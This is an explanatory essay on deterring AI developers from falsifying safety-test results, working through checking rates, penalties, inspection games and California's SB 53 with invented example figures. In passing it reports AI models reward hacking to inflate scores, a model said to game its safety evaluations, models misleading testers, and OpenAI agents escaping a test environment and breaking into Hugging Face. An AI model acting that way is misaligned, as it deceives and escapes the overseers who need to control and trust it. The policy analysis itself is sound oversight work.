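# Deterring falsified AI safety results: how hard a regulator should check and how severely it should punish

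## What a falsified safety result is and how a regulator can respond

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous behaviour before release and report the results. Regulators rely on those reports because they have few other ways of knowing what a new model can do. A developer that would lose money by reporting a bad result therefore has a reason to falsely report a good one. The regulator can respond by checking reports, which costs money each time, or by threatening penalties for false ones, which costs little but doesn't deter a developer that expects not to be caught. In practice a regulator will usually want to do some of both, and the difficulty is deciding how much of each to use.

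### What developers report and what the regulator sees

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful. For example, OpenAI judged in its September 2026 post *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one such test, in which the company has its strongest models try to break out of the sealed computing environments where it trains them. A risk assessment combines results like these into a judgement about whether the model is safe enough to use or release.

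Developers publish much of this in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. California now requires publication under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must post its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, when it releases a new frontier model. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a system card can satisfy that duty. Other results go only to the authorities. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).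 A California State Assembly analysis of the bill notes that these summaries are confidential.

Whichever route the result takes, the regulator usually receives a description of a test that the developer designed, ran and scored itself. Internal review does not change this. At OpenAI, for example, the reviewers are the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board. Outsiders see even less, because developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits, points out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

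Part of the gap is deliberate. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, California's legislators left them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and left government bodies to verify their claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this division of labour in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, but add that California needs to become better able to evaluate those claims. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

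Governments sometimes get to examine a model themselves. The United States government cleared GPT-5.6 for release in June 2026 under a voluntary scheme of pre-release access, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. But under a voluntary scheme, a developer can decline to give access.

### Why a developer might misreport

The obvious motive for falsifying a safety result is to release a model sooner. A model that fails a safety test may be delayed, which is expensive. OpenAI, for example, says that its safety requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards. A developer in that position could overstate how safe its model is.

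It could also overstate what the model can do, in order to attract money. Investors and insurers depend on developers' claims much as regulators do. California drew $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The two temptations can conflict over the same model, because investors want to hear that it is powerful and regulators want to hear that it is not dangerously so. A frank report of a dangerous capability, such as OpenAI's on Astra, reduces the developer's freedom to release the model but also advertises it, so the report is weaker evidence of candour than it appears.

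Outsiders can also detect overstated capability more easily than overstated safety. Customers who try a model soon learn whether it writes good code. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a safety claim is a claim that hazardous behaviour is absent, and that one failure in a thousand matters more than the 999 successes. Ordinary use may never reveal that failure, or may reveal it only after the harm has happened. Overstated safety is therefore the harder problem for a regulator and the one that most needs deliberate checking.

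### Invention, selection, preparation and error

Suppose a model has to pass a safety test and the published report records an undeserved pass. This can happen in at least four ways.

A developer can falsify a safety result by inventing it, recording a pass when the model failed or nobody ran the test. It can also report only favourable runs. If the safeguards failed in seven runs out of ten and the developer published only the other three, every number in the report would be accurate, but readers would be misled. Or it can prepare the model only for the test, for instance by training it to refuse the exact test questions while knowing that the model still answers them when they are reworded. A regulator that reran the test would then get the same score.

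The remaining possibility is honest error. The scoring software may contain a mistake, or the model may have found a way to raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward hacking rates from a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates come from a particular set of test scenarios and don't estimate how many published safety results are wrong, but they show that a developer can pass on a false score in good faith.

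A *falsified result* is a safety or capability result that the developer knows is untrue when reporting it, so an honest error never counts. An invented score always counts. Selective reporting and preparation for the test count when the developer draws a conclusion about the model that the developer knows is wrong, such as that its safeguards work.

A penalty for false statements applies to some kinds of falsification more easily than others. California's ban, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes, covers any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" but exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Invented results clearly fall under such a rule. Selective reporting can count as misleading, but an enforcer has to learn that the missing runs exist and then show that they mattered. Preparing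 a model for the test is harder to penalize, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also ordinary safety work, and the difference may lie only in what the developer knew about the model's behaviour outside the test. As worded, the exemption covers an honest error only if the statement was reasonable, so a sincere but careless developer can still be penalized.

Disputed judgements are a separate matter, and they account for some of the best-known disputes so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently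 over long periods, and judged that it could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, only proxy tests and expert opinion. Rerunning those tests and getting identical results would not help a regulator settle the dispute.

### The record so far

As of late 2026, no one appears to have publicly proven that a frontier developer fabricated a safety result. Existing accusations, some of them serious, concern other things.

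The nearest case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Bonta says the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were getting out (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about the incident (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging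 Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled. Even if the state proved every allegation in these accounts, it would show that OpenAI misdescribed how it ran its tests, not that it invented a result.

Other accusations are less like falsifying a safety result. The Midas Project made another complaint in September 2026, about an alleged omission. It said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control over its models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the missing items were risk levels for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, which had assessed both models under a different internal framework, denies any breach. Florida's suit alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, which is a general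 claim about a product (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, employees of the two companies described models that mislead their testers, not companies that invent findings.

This clean record is not very reassuring, because so few people are in a position to find a fabricated result. The share of all reports that a regulator exposes as false is the share that are false, multiplied by the chance that a report is checked and the chance that the check catches a false one. If one report in ten were false, and a regulator checked one in a hundred with a method that caught four false reports in five, it would expose 8 reports in every 10,000. Frontier developers publish far fewer reports than that, so the record would probably be clean whether falsification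 was rare or fairly common.

Other independent scrutiny is also limited. Navaie examined ten research papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values) and found none that cited independent verification of its central claim, though this was a small pilot coded by one person. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. They think only the highest could rule out significant deception by the developer, and they consider it not yet feasible. Developers do sometimes disclose damaging facts. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. This is some evidence of openness, but it is little evidence about the results a developer might prefer to keep quiet.

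### Checking, punishing and a worked example

A *check*, or verification, is the regulator's examination of whether a reported result is true. The examiner might rerun the test, read the original logs or interview the staff who ran it. The regulator can do this itself or leave it to a *third-party auditor*, a body independent of both the regulator and the developer. Before paying for a check, the regulator may have a *signal*, meaning information about whether the report is true, such as a whistleblower's tip.

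A regulator can punish falsification only after somebody has found it. The punishment is also often a *limited penalty*, because the law may cap it, the developer may not have the assets to pay it, or the regulator may have no sanction except refusing approval. A regulator may also announce frequent checks and then fail to carry them out once they no longer seem worthwhile. *Commitment* is a regulator's ability to bind itself to a checking rule in advance and follow it even then.

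Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion knows that its model has failed a required safety test, but can still report a pass. The figures here and in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Checking probability: the chance that the regulator checks a given report | The regulator's choice |
| *c* | Cost of one check | $10 million |
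| *d* | Detection rate: the chance that a check of a false report finds it false | 0.8 |
| *f* | False-alarm rate: the chance that a check wrongly finds a true report false | Depends on the method |
| *b* | Gain: what the developer earns if the regulator accepts its false report | $200 million |
| *F* | Penalty: what a detected falsifier loses on top of the gain it forgoes | Depends on the law |
| *H* | Expected harm that the public avoids when a check catches a false report | $250 million |

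If the developer reports the failure truthfully, it gains nothing and pays nothing. If it reports a pass and the falsification goes unnoticed, it earns $200 million. If a check exposes the falsification, which happens with probability *a·d*, it forgoes the $200 million and pays *F*. Falsifying is no longer profitable on average once *a·d* is at least *b*/(*b*+*F*). This threshold is the *deterrence condition*. A fine of 1% of turnover would be $200 million, equal to the gain.

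Checking this report would cost the regulator $10 million and spare the public 0.8 × $250 million, or $200 million, in harm on average. But the regulator does not know that the report is false. If the model had passed, the check would have cost the same $10 million and prevented no harm.

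## The developer's calculation and the limits of high penalties

### When falsifying stops paying

The deterrence condition comes from comparing what a false report earns on average with the zero that an honest one earns. With probability *a·d*, the chance of exposure, a falsifier pays the penalty *F*. Otherwise it earns the gain *b*. On average, falsifying therefore earns

(1 − *a·d*) × *b* − *a·d* × *F*.

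Falsifying isn't worthwhile when this amount is zero or less. Collecting the terms that contain *a·d* gives *b* ≤ *a·d* × (*b* + *F*), and dividing both sides by *b* + *F* gives the deterrence condition, *a·d* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *F*). The sum *b* + *F* is how much worse off a falsifier is if caught than if not caught.

In the worked example the gain is $200 million. With a penalty of $600 million, the chance of exposure has to be at least 200/800, or 0.25. A check catches only four false reports in five, so the regulator has to check at least 0.25/0.8, or 31.25%, of reports. If it checked every report, the chance of exposure would be 0.8 and a penalty of $50 million would be just enough to deter the developer. A smaller penalty would fail however often the regulator checked, because one false report in five gets past the check and earns $200 million.

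The calculation leaves out the cost of preparing a false report. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on auditing the reasoning that AI systems submit with their proposals, starts from the same payoffs and includes that cost. Its printed inequality adds the extra cost of a misleading report to the gain, but the payoffs imply that it should be subtracted, because it reduces what the developer gains by lying. If a false report cost $20 million more to prepare than an honest one, the chance of exposure needed to deter it would fall from 0.25 to 180/800, or 0.225. Inventing a score costs almost nothing, so this helps the regulator mainly against developers that prepare a model specially for the test.

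A more important assumption is that exposure comes before the developer has profited. An investigation may take months, and by then the model may have been on sale for most of its commercial life. A developer that keeps its gain even if exposed earns *b* − *a·d* × *F* on average from falsifying, so the penalty has to be at least *b*/(*a·d*) to deter it. At a 0.25 chance of exposure, the minimum penalty rises from $600 million to $800 million. The difference always equals the gain, so a regulator that can confiscate the profit and impose the original $600 million penalty achieves the same deterrence.

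Economists who study law enforcement mostly use this late-detection version and tend to base the fine on harm. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) derive a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the example, that is $250 million divided by 0.25, or $1 billion. A fine of that size deters every developer whose gain is smaller than the harm it would cause. The regulator needs to estimate the harm but not the gain, which helps because a developer knows much better than any official how much it would gain from an early release.

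### Becker's case for high penalties

Many combinations of checking and punishment satisfy the deterrence condition, and they differ in cost. Each row of this table shows a combination that is just enough to deter the developer in the example. The last column is the checking probability times the $10 million cost of a check.

| Penalty *F* | Necessary chance of exposure *a·d* | Necessary checking probability *a* | Expected checking cost per report |
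|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.8 | 1 | $10 million |
| $200 million | 0.5 | 0.625 | $6.25 million |
| $600 million | 0.25 | 0.3125 | $3.1 million |
| $1,800 million | 0.1 | 0.125 | $1.25 million |

The classic case for the bottom row is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted by the National Bureau of Economic Research in 1974). Becker assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Raising the chance of conviction requires more police, judges and juries, but raising a fine uses almost no resources because the fine only moves money from the offender to the rest of society. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the state can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and have the same number of offences at lower cost. Becker concludes that in this case the cheapest policy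 is a chance of conviction close to zero and a fine large enough to make up for it.

Becker didn't formally set a ceiling on fines. Later economists did, and Polinsky and Shavell give the usual proof that the best fine is everything the offender owns. If a fine were smaller than that, the state could raise it and spend less on detection while keeping the expected fine the same. Nobody would behave differently and the state would save money, so the smaller fine can't have been the best one.

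That conclusion is stronger than the worked example needs, because the first increase in the penalty produces most of the saving. Raising the penalty from $50 million to $600 million saves $6.9 million per report in checking costs. Tripling it to $1,800 million saves another $1.9 million, and no further increase could save more than the remaining $1.25 million. The case for raising small penalties to substantial ones is therefore much stronger than the case for raising substantial penalties to ruinous ones. These figures also depend on the regulator checking at the stated rate, although it has less reason to do so once developers have stopped falsifying results.

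### Developers that cannot pay

A regulator cannot collect the full penalty if it exceeds the developer's assets. If the developer in the example were a start-up with $100 million, it could lose no more than that, so the chance of exposure would have to be 200/300 to deter it. The regulator would then have to check 83% of the start-up's reports, at an expected cost of $8.3 million per report. If the start-up had less than $50 million, even checking every report would not deter it from submitting false ones, though the checks would still catch most of them.

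Polinsky and Shavell accept that fines deter too little when assets are small, and consider adding prison. They would use it only after raising the fine as high as possible, because prison costs the state money and a fine does not. They find personal criminal liability particularly useful inside companies, because the worst an employer can usually do to employees is withhold pay or dismiss them, which may not be enough to stop serious misconduct. For safety results, the obvious person to hold liable is the manager who signs the report. But the manager has to be within the regulator's reach and someone has to prove what the manager knew, so personal liability is not a complete substitute for fining a solvent company.

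A large developer could pay far more than $100 million, but that alone doesn't justify basing a single maximum fine on what the richest company can pay. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) shows that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest offenders and may be below the wealth of most offenders.

By limiting penalties, the law can also make a rich company behave like one that cannot afford a large fine. Houba, Motchenkova and Wen (2011), in *Antitrust Enforcement and Marginal Deterrence*, study fines for price-fixing under several legal principles and find that one of them, which takes account of bankruptcy, guarantees cartels abnormal profits. A cap on the penalty in an AI law would have a similar effect wherever the gain from falsifying was large relative to the cap.

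### Developers that dislike risk

On Becker's assumption, a 10% chance of losing $2 billion is no worse than a 25% chance of losing $800 million. Many people would prefer the smaller, likelier loss. Polinsky and Shavell show that such risk aversion has two opposing effects. Risk-averse offenders are easier to deter, so the state can check even less. But those who offend anyway live with the possibility of a devastating fine, and Polinsky and Shavell count that burden as a loss to society. The best fine is then generally below the maximum, and the state spends more on detection to compensate.

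The risk that a large fine imposes on offenders may seem an odd reason to be lenient with people who falsify safety results. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) examines offences that society would always like to prevent, as opposed to those that sometimes do more good than harm. If the threat of a fine deters everyone, nobody bears that risk, and the largest possible fine does no harm. If deterring everyone is too expensive, some people still bear the risk, which is again a reason for a lower fine.

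Kaplow illustrates both cases with people who start with 12 units of wealth and can commit an offence that does 1 unit of harm. Nine in ten would gain 0.1 from it and the rest would gain 1. When detection is cheap, the best policy is to deter everyone with the maximum fine of 13 units and a detection probability of about 4%. When detection is expensive, the best policy is to deter only the people with small gains. The best fine is then 9.84, although the state could collect about 11.9.

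Falsification in the worked example is the kind of offence Kaplow describes, because it does $250 million of harm for a $200 million gain. An honest developer would risk punishment only if a check could wrongly find its report false. Risk aversion is therefore a fairly weak argument against high penalties for falsification, unless the regulator expects many developers to falsify results anyway.

Some developers may instead like risk. The owners of a company that is about to run out of money keep the winnings if a gamble succeeds and leave much of the loss to creditors if it fails. Becker shows that an offender who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionally higher punishment. For such offenders, the cheapest policy generally combines a moderate punishment with a real chance of conviction.

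The chance of exposure also has no effect unless the developer believes in it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people may take a year or more to notice a change in enforcement, and may be unable to tell very small probabilities apart. This is a particular problem when a regulator receives a few dozen reports a year and checks one in eight, because developers will see very few checks and will have to guess the rate from official announcements.

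### When every offence carries the top penalty

A uniform maximum penalty punishes a small deception as severely as a large one, so it gives a developer no reason to stop at the small one. Stigler (1974) makes this objection in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, noting that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence *marginal deterrence*.

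A developer might choose between dropping some bad test runs and inventing the whole result. Suppose it has more to gain than the developer in the worked example, with $250 million from dropping the runs and $400 million from inventing the result. The chance of exposure is 0.1 and the penalty is $1,800 million for either. Dropping runs earns it $45 million on average (0.9 × 250 − 0.1 × 1,800), and inventing the result earns it $180 million, so it invents the result. If the regulator cut the penalty for dropping runs to $300 million, dropping them would earn $195 million on average and become the better choice.

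But the lower penalty would tempt other developers to drop runs. With a $1,800 million penalty, dropping runs is profitable only for a developer that would gain more than $200 million from it. A $300 million penalty lowers that threshold to about $33 million. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this conflict between steering the worst offenders towards lesser offences and deterring everyone else. Which matters more depends on how many developers the top penalty fails to deter, and if it deters all of them, a graded scale has no benefit.

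Polinsky and Shavell also give a reason for graded penalties that doesn't depend on steering offenders toward less harmful offences. A single inspection can often uncover several kinds of offence, and the inspection rate then has to be high enough to deter the most harmful. Since the same rate applies to the minor ones, the state can deter those with smaller fines. A regulator's checks would often work like this. For example, an examiner who reads the original logs to see whether a developer ran a test at all will probably also see any runs it didn't report.

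Graded penalties do demand more of each check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a mathematical study of how to combine audits with penalties, notes that if the penalty doesn't depend on the truth, an audit only has to detect that the report differs from the truth, without establishing what the truth is. With graded penalties, an examiner who finds that a model didn't pass may also have to work out how badly it failed.

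### Spending on concealment

A developer can spend money to reduce the chance of exposure, which so far has depended only on the regulator. Each percentage point of reduction is worth 1% of *b* + *F* to the developer, which is $8 million when the penalty is $600 million and $20 million when the penalty is $1,800 million. Malik (1990) shows in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that when offenders can pay to avoid detection, the best fine is not necessarily the highest possible.

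Suppose a developer can pay $100 million for a method of concealment that reduces the chance of exposure by ten percentage points. Under the policy with a $600 million penalty, the chance falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and falsifying with concealment loses $20 million on average. Under the policy with a $1,800 million penalty, which relies on rarer checks, the chance falls from 0.1 to zero, and falsifying with concealment earns $100 million. This result depends on how the concealment works. A method that halved the chance of exposure would be worth $100 million under both policies, so falsifying would be profitable under either if the method cost less than that.

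It is unclear how common this is. Heyes (1994) reports extensive but anecdotal evidence that companies have made themselves harder for environmental inspectors to examine. A regulator can also limit the opportunity by inspecting without warning. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* extends Malik's model and finds that the best fine may be below the maximum when inspections are announced in advance, but is the maximum when they are a surprise. This is probably because a warning gives an offender time to hide things.

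A company can also conceal violations by choosing not to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen on companies that may prefer not to look because discovering and reporting their employees' violations would make them liable. The danger is greater with falsification, because a developer falsifies a result only if it knows that the result it reports is untrue. If the penalty for knowing falsehood is very high and carelessness carries nothing comparable, managers benefit from never asking how the test was run.

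### Courts that hesitate

Whoever imposes the penalty may be less willing to do so when it is severe. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that if courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Setting every penalty at the maximum may then encourage crime. *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment* (2018) adds that a court might convict the offender of a less serious offense instead. Becker had already conceded that reluctant judges and juries could make a moderate punishment the cheapest one.

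The bottom row of the table assumes that courts impose the $1,800 million penalty every time a check exposes falsification. If modest reluctance led them to impose it in only two out of every three such cases, falsifying would earn the developer $60 million on average, at a checking rate that was supposed to make it worthless. A judge who is uncomfortable with bankrupting a company could easily avoid doing so by accepting the explanation that the scoring software contained a mistake, which may be true.

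The objection is weaker for civil fines, which usually require less proof than a criminal conviction. It is also weaker when the evidence is very clear, for example when the logs show that nobody ran the test.

### Leaving the scheme or saying less

Developers can avoid a penalty for false statements by making fewer statements. If a scheme is voluntary, like the pre-release access that the United States government had to GPT-5.6, they can decline to join. Even an honest developer might decline if it feared that a check would wrongly find its statements false. High penalties in a voluntary scheme may therefore give the regulator more reliable reports, but from fewer developers.

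A developer that has to report can still be vague. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't and wants to seem better than it is. Lying has a cost that grows with the size of the lie, and penalties from random audits are one source of that cost. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts every claim, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than it was. Higher lying costs reduce the exaggeration but never eliminate it, and the best senders remain hard to tell apart because their claims cluster at the top of the scale.

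These results fit a graded risk score better than a simple pass or fail. But Kartik also lets the sender make vague statements or stay silent without penalty, and this part of the model applies to any report. As the penalty for lying becomes prohibitive, the model approaches one in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Economists have long known that silence may not help the sender much in that case. A sender with good news will reveal it, so the receiver treats silence as bad news, which gives every sender except those with the worst news a reason to speak.

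A regulator can treat a missing or vague result as a failed test. This works well if the developer needs approval to release its model, but badly if it can publish a short, careful document that contains no false sentences and release the model anyway. High penalties are therefore much safer alongside a duty to report specific results than on their own.

### Harm that a penalty cannot undo

A penalty comes too late for people already harmed by a falsely reported model. If a single false report could lead to $100 billion of damage, the harm-based fine at a 0.25 chance of exposure would be $400 billion, which no court could collect because it equals twenty years of the example developer's turnover.

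Deterrence depends on the developer's gain, however, so it doesn't require a fine of that size. A $600 million penalty will make falsifying unprofitable for a developer that stands to gain $200 million, even if the possible harm is vast. The size of the harm still matters because deterrence sometimes fails. A developer may underestimate the chance of exposure, or a manager may falsify a result to save their career without considering what the company could lose.

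In those cases, a check that finishes before release can prevent the harm, which a penalty can't do. The regulator catches a quarter of the false reports that developers submit anyway if it uses a $600 million penalty and checks 31.25% of reports, but only a tenth if it uses a $1,800 million penalty and checks 12.5%. The second policy saves $1.9 million per report in checking costs but lets through an extra 15% of the false reports, each of which does $250 million of harm. If more than 5% of all reports are false despite the threat of a penalty, the extra harm exceeds the saving.

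That threshold falls quickly as the stakes rise. If each false report did $10 billion of harm, the cheaper policy would be a mistake if more than about one report in 800 were false. A regulator that worries about catastrophic risks should therefore check before release, and considerably more often than deterrence alone requires. It can also prevent harm directly by suspending a model's release. Polinsky and Shavell discuss similar sanctions, such as taking away a company's right to operate in a particular field.

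### Discounts for owning up

A regulator can also learn about false reports from the developers that filed them, if it sets the penalty for confessing low enough. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender who faces a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection expects to lose $100 by keeping quiet. If the fine for confessing is $99, the offender will confess, and the expected fine for committing the offence falls by only $1.

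The same approach works for a developer that has already profited from a false report. With a penalty of $800 million and a 0.25 chance of exposure, keeping quiet costs it $200 million on average, so the regulator can charge slightly less than that if it comes forward. A developer that hasn't yet profited needs a lower fine, since withdrawing the false report already costs it the $200 million gain. If the full penalty is $600 million, keeping quiet is worth zero on average, and even a small fine would deter it from confessing. The regulator could waive the fine or raise the full penalty to $700 million. With the higher penalty, keeping quiet would cost the developer $25 million on average, so it would accept any smaller fine for confessing.

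A developer that had done this calculation correctly wouldn't have falsified the result. But circumstances can change after it submits a report. A new chief executive may discover what a predecessor did, or a dismissed engineer may start talking to journalists and make exposure more likely. The discount gives the developer a reason to act on what it has learned. It also makes internal investigation less risky, so the developer has less reason to avoid it.

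Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two benefits of self-reporting. The state doesn't have to detect the people who confess, and those people face a certain punishment instead of an uncertain one, which they value if they dislike risk. For safety results, the saving in detection would be modest. If 5% of reports were false and every developer responsible confessed, a regulator that would otherwise have checked 31.25% of those reports would save about $160,000 per report, averaged over all reports received. It would have to keep checking the remaining reports at the same rate, because the threat of a check makes confession attractive.

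Early warning is worth far more. Polinsky and Shavell note that prompt confession can limit the damage, as when a company reports a toxic leak in time to contain it. In the example, a confession before release prevents the full $250 million of harm, compared with an average of $62.5 million from a 25% chance of exposure.

The discount has to end when the developer learns that a check is coming, since otherwise every falsifier would wait to see whether the regulator had picked its report. Combining generous discounts with very high penalties also carries some risk. In a model by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), cartels respond to tougher fines by spending more on avoiding detection, and then overcharge their customers by more because they are less likely to be caught. This happens only when the authorities also run a leniency programme for firms that confess. Nobody has shown that AI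 developers would do the same, but a regulator that introduces a discount shouldn't assume that it can then raise the full penalty without side effects.

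## Why harsher penalties can leave falsification unchanged

A regulator can use the deterrence condition to work out how often it must check, but the condition gives it no reason to keep checking that often. If the threat works, developers report honestly, and the regulator spends $10 million per check to confirm true reports. A regulator that decides whether each check is worth its cost would then check less often, and developers that expected this would start to falsify again.

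Game theorists study this problem with the *inspection game*, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces it to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing and environmental monitoring.

### The developer and the regulator as opponents

If the regulator in the worked example has to assign its examiners before the failing developer's report arrives, neither side knows what the other has chosen. The table shows each side's average result in this case, in millions of dollars, with a penalty of $600 million. The regulator's losses include its spending on checks and the harm that false reports do to the public.

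| | Regulator checks | Regulator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer falsifies | Developer −440, regulator −60 | Developer +200, regulator −250 |
| Developer reports honestly | Developer 0, regulator −10 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

The payoffs in the top left cell account for checks missing one false report in five. The falsifier keeps $200 million if the check misses the false report and loses $600 million if the check catches it, for an average loss of $440 million. The regulator pays $10 million for the check, and the public still suffers an average of $50 million in harm.

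In every cell, one side would do better by changing its choice. The developer is better off being honest if the regulator checks and falsifying if it doesn't. The regulator is better off checking if the developer falsifies and not checking if the developer is honest. A pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone is a *Nash equilibrium*, and this game has none in *pure strategies*, meaning strategies in which each side always makes the same choice.

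It does have an equilibrium in which both sides are unpredictable. Let *q* be the share of failing developers that falsify. A check of a false report prevents *d·H* of harm on average, so a check of a randomly chosen failing developer prevents *q·d·H*. If that is more than the cost *c*, the regulator will want to check everyone, and if it is less, the regulator will want to check no one. It is willing to check some and not others only when

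*q* = *c*/(*d·H*) = 10/(0.8 × 250) = 5%.

Developers are willing to vary their behaviour only when falsifying earns zero on average, which is the deterrence condition with an equals sign:

*a* = *b*/(*d*(*b* + *F*)) = 200/(0.8 × 800) = 31.25%.

The 5% can describe a population in which one failing developer in twenty falsifies its results, perhaps because it has slightly more to gain or fewer scruples than the others. This reading doesn't require any chief executive to decide at random.

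The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows which models failed. If a fifth of models fail and the regulator can't tell which, checking is worthwhile only when at least 5% of all reports are false, so a quarter of the failing developers falsify. If fewer than 5% of models fail, checking a random report is never worth the cost, so a regulator that decides case by case checks nothing and every failing developer falsifies.

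### What changes with the penalty and what doesn't

The penalty *F* appears in the formula for *a* but not in the formula for *q*. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

| Situation | Failing developers that falsify, *q* | Checking probability, *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty $600 million, check costs $10 million | 5% | 31.25% |
| Penalty raised to $1,800 million | 5% | 12.5% |
| Cost of a check halved to $5 million | 2.5% | 31.25% |
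| Gain from falsifying doubled to $400 million | 5% | 50% |
| Penalty cut to $40 million | 100% | 100% |

Tripling the penalty leaves falsification where it was. At first fewer developers falsify, but then checks find less, the regulator does fewer of them, and falsifying becomes attractive again. This continues until the share of false reports returns to the level at which a check is just worth its cost. Halving the cost of a check, however, halves falsification. The regulator ends up checking no more often than before, but checks are now worthwhile when half as many developers falsify, so any rise above that level would prompt more checks.

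The public doesn't even gain from the saving on checks. With a $600 million penalty, checks cost $3.1 million per failing developer and undetected falsification does $9.4 million of harm on average, for a total of $12.5 million. With a $1,800 million penalty, checks cost $1.25 million, but more false reports go undetected and the harm rises to $11.25 million, so the total is still $12.5 million.

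The most important exception to this paradox, shown in the last row of the table, is a penalty below $50 million, which can't deter falsification at any checking rate. Every failing developer then falsifies, and the regulator checks every report because each check prevents far more harm than it costs. Raising the penalty from $40 million to $60 million would cut falsification from 100% to 5%, but raising it further would have no effect. If a check cost more than the $200 million of harm it prevents, the regulator would never check, so no penalty would deter falsification.

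### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument famous. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) compares deciding whether to go out without an umbrella when it might rain with deciding whether to speed when the police might be about. The chance of rain doesn't depend on who goes out, but the police have a reason not to patrol if nobody speeds. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent like the weather, and he argues that Becker and later economists who study crime commit it.

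His theorems also show that larger rewards for honest behaviour reduce enforcement and leave the violation rate unchanged, for the same reason that harsher punishments do. He applies the result to regulated industries, where he expects larger fines to have no lasting effect on how often firms break the rules. The way to reduce violations is instead to change the monitoring agency's incentives.

Tsebelis anticipates the objection that real people don't calculate like this. He argues that the same equilibrium emerges if the players are unsure of each other's payoffs, or if they gradually shift towards whichever choice has worked better. His empirical support is weaker. He cites a 1978 review that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter, and treats this as indirect confirmation of his model. But studies can miss a real effect, for example because the data are poor or because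 legislators raise penalties when crime is already rising.

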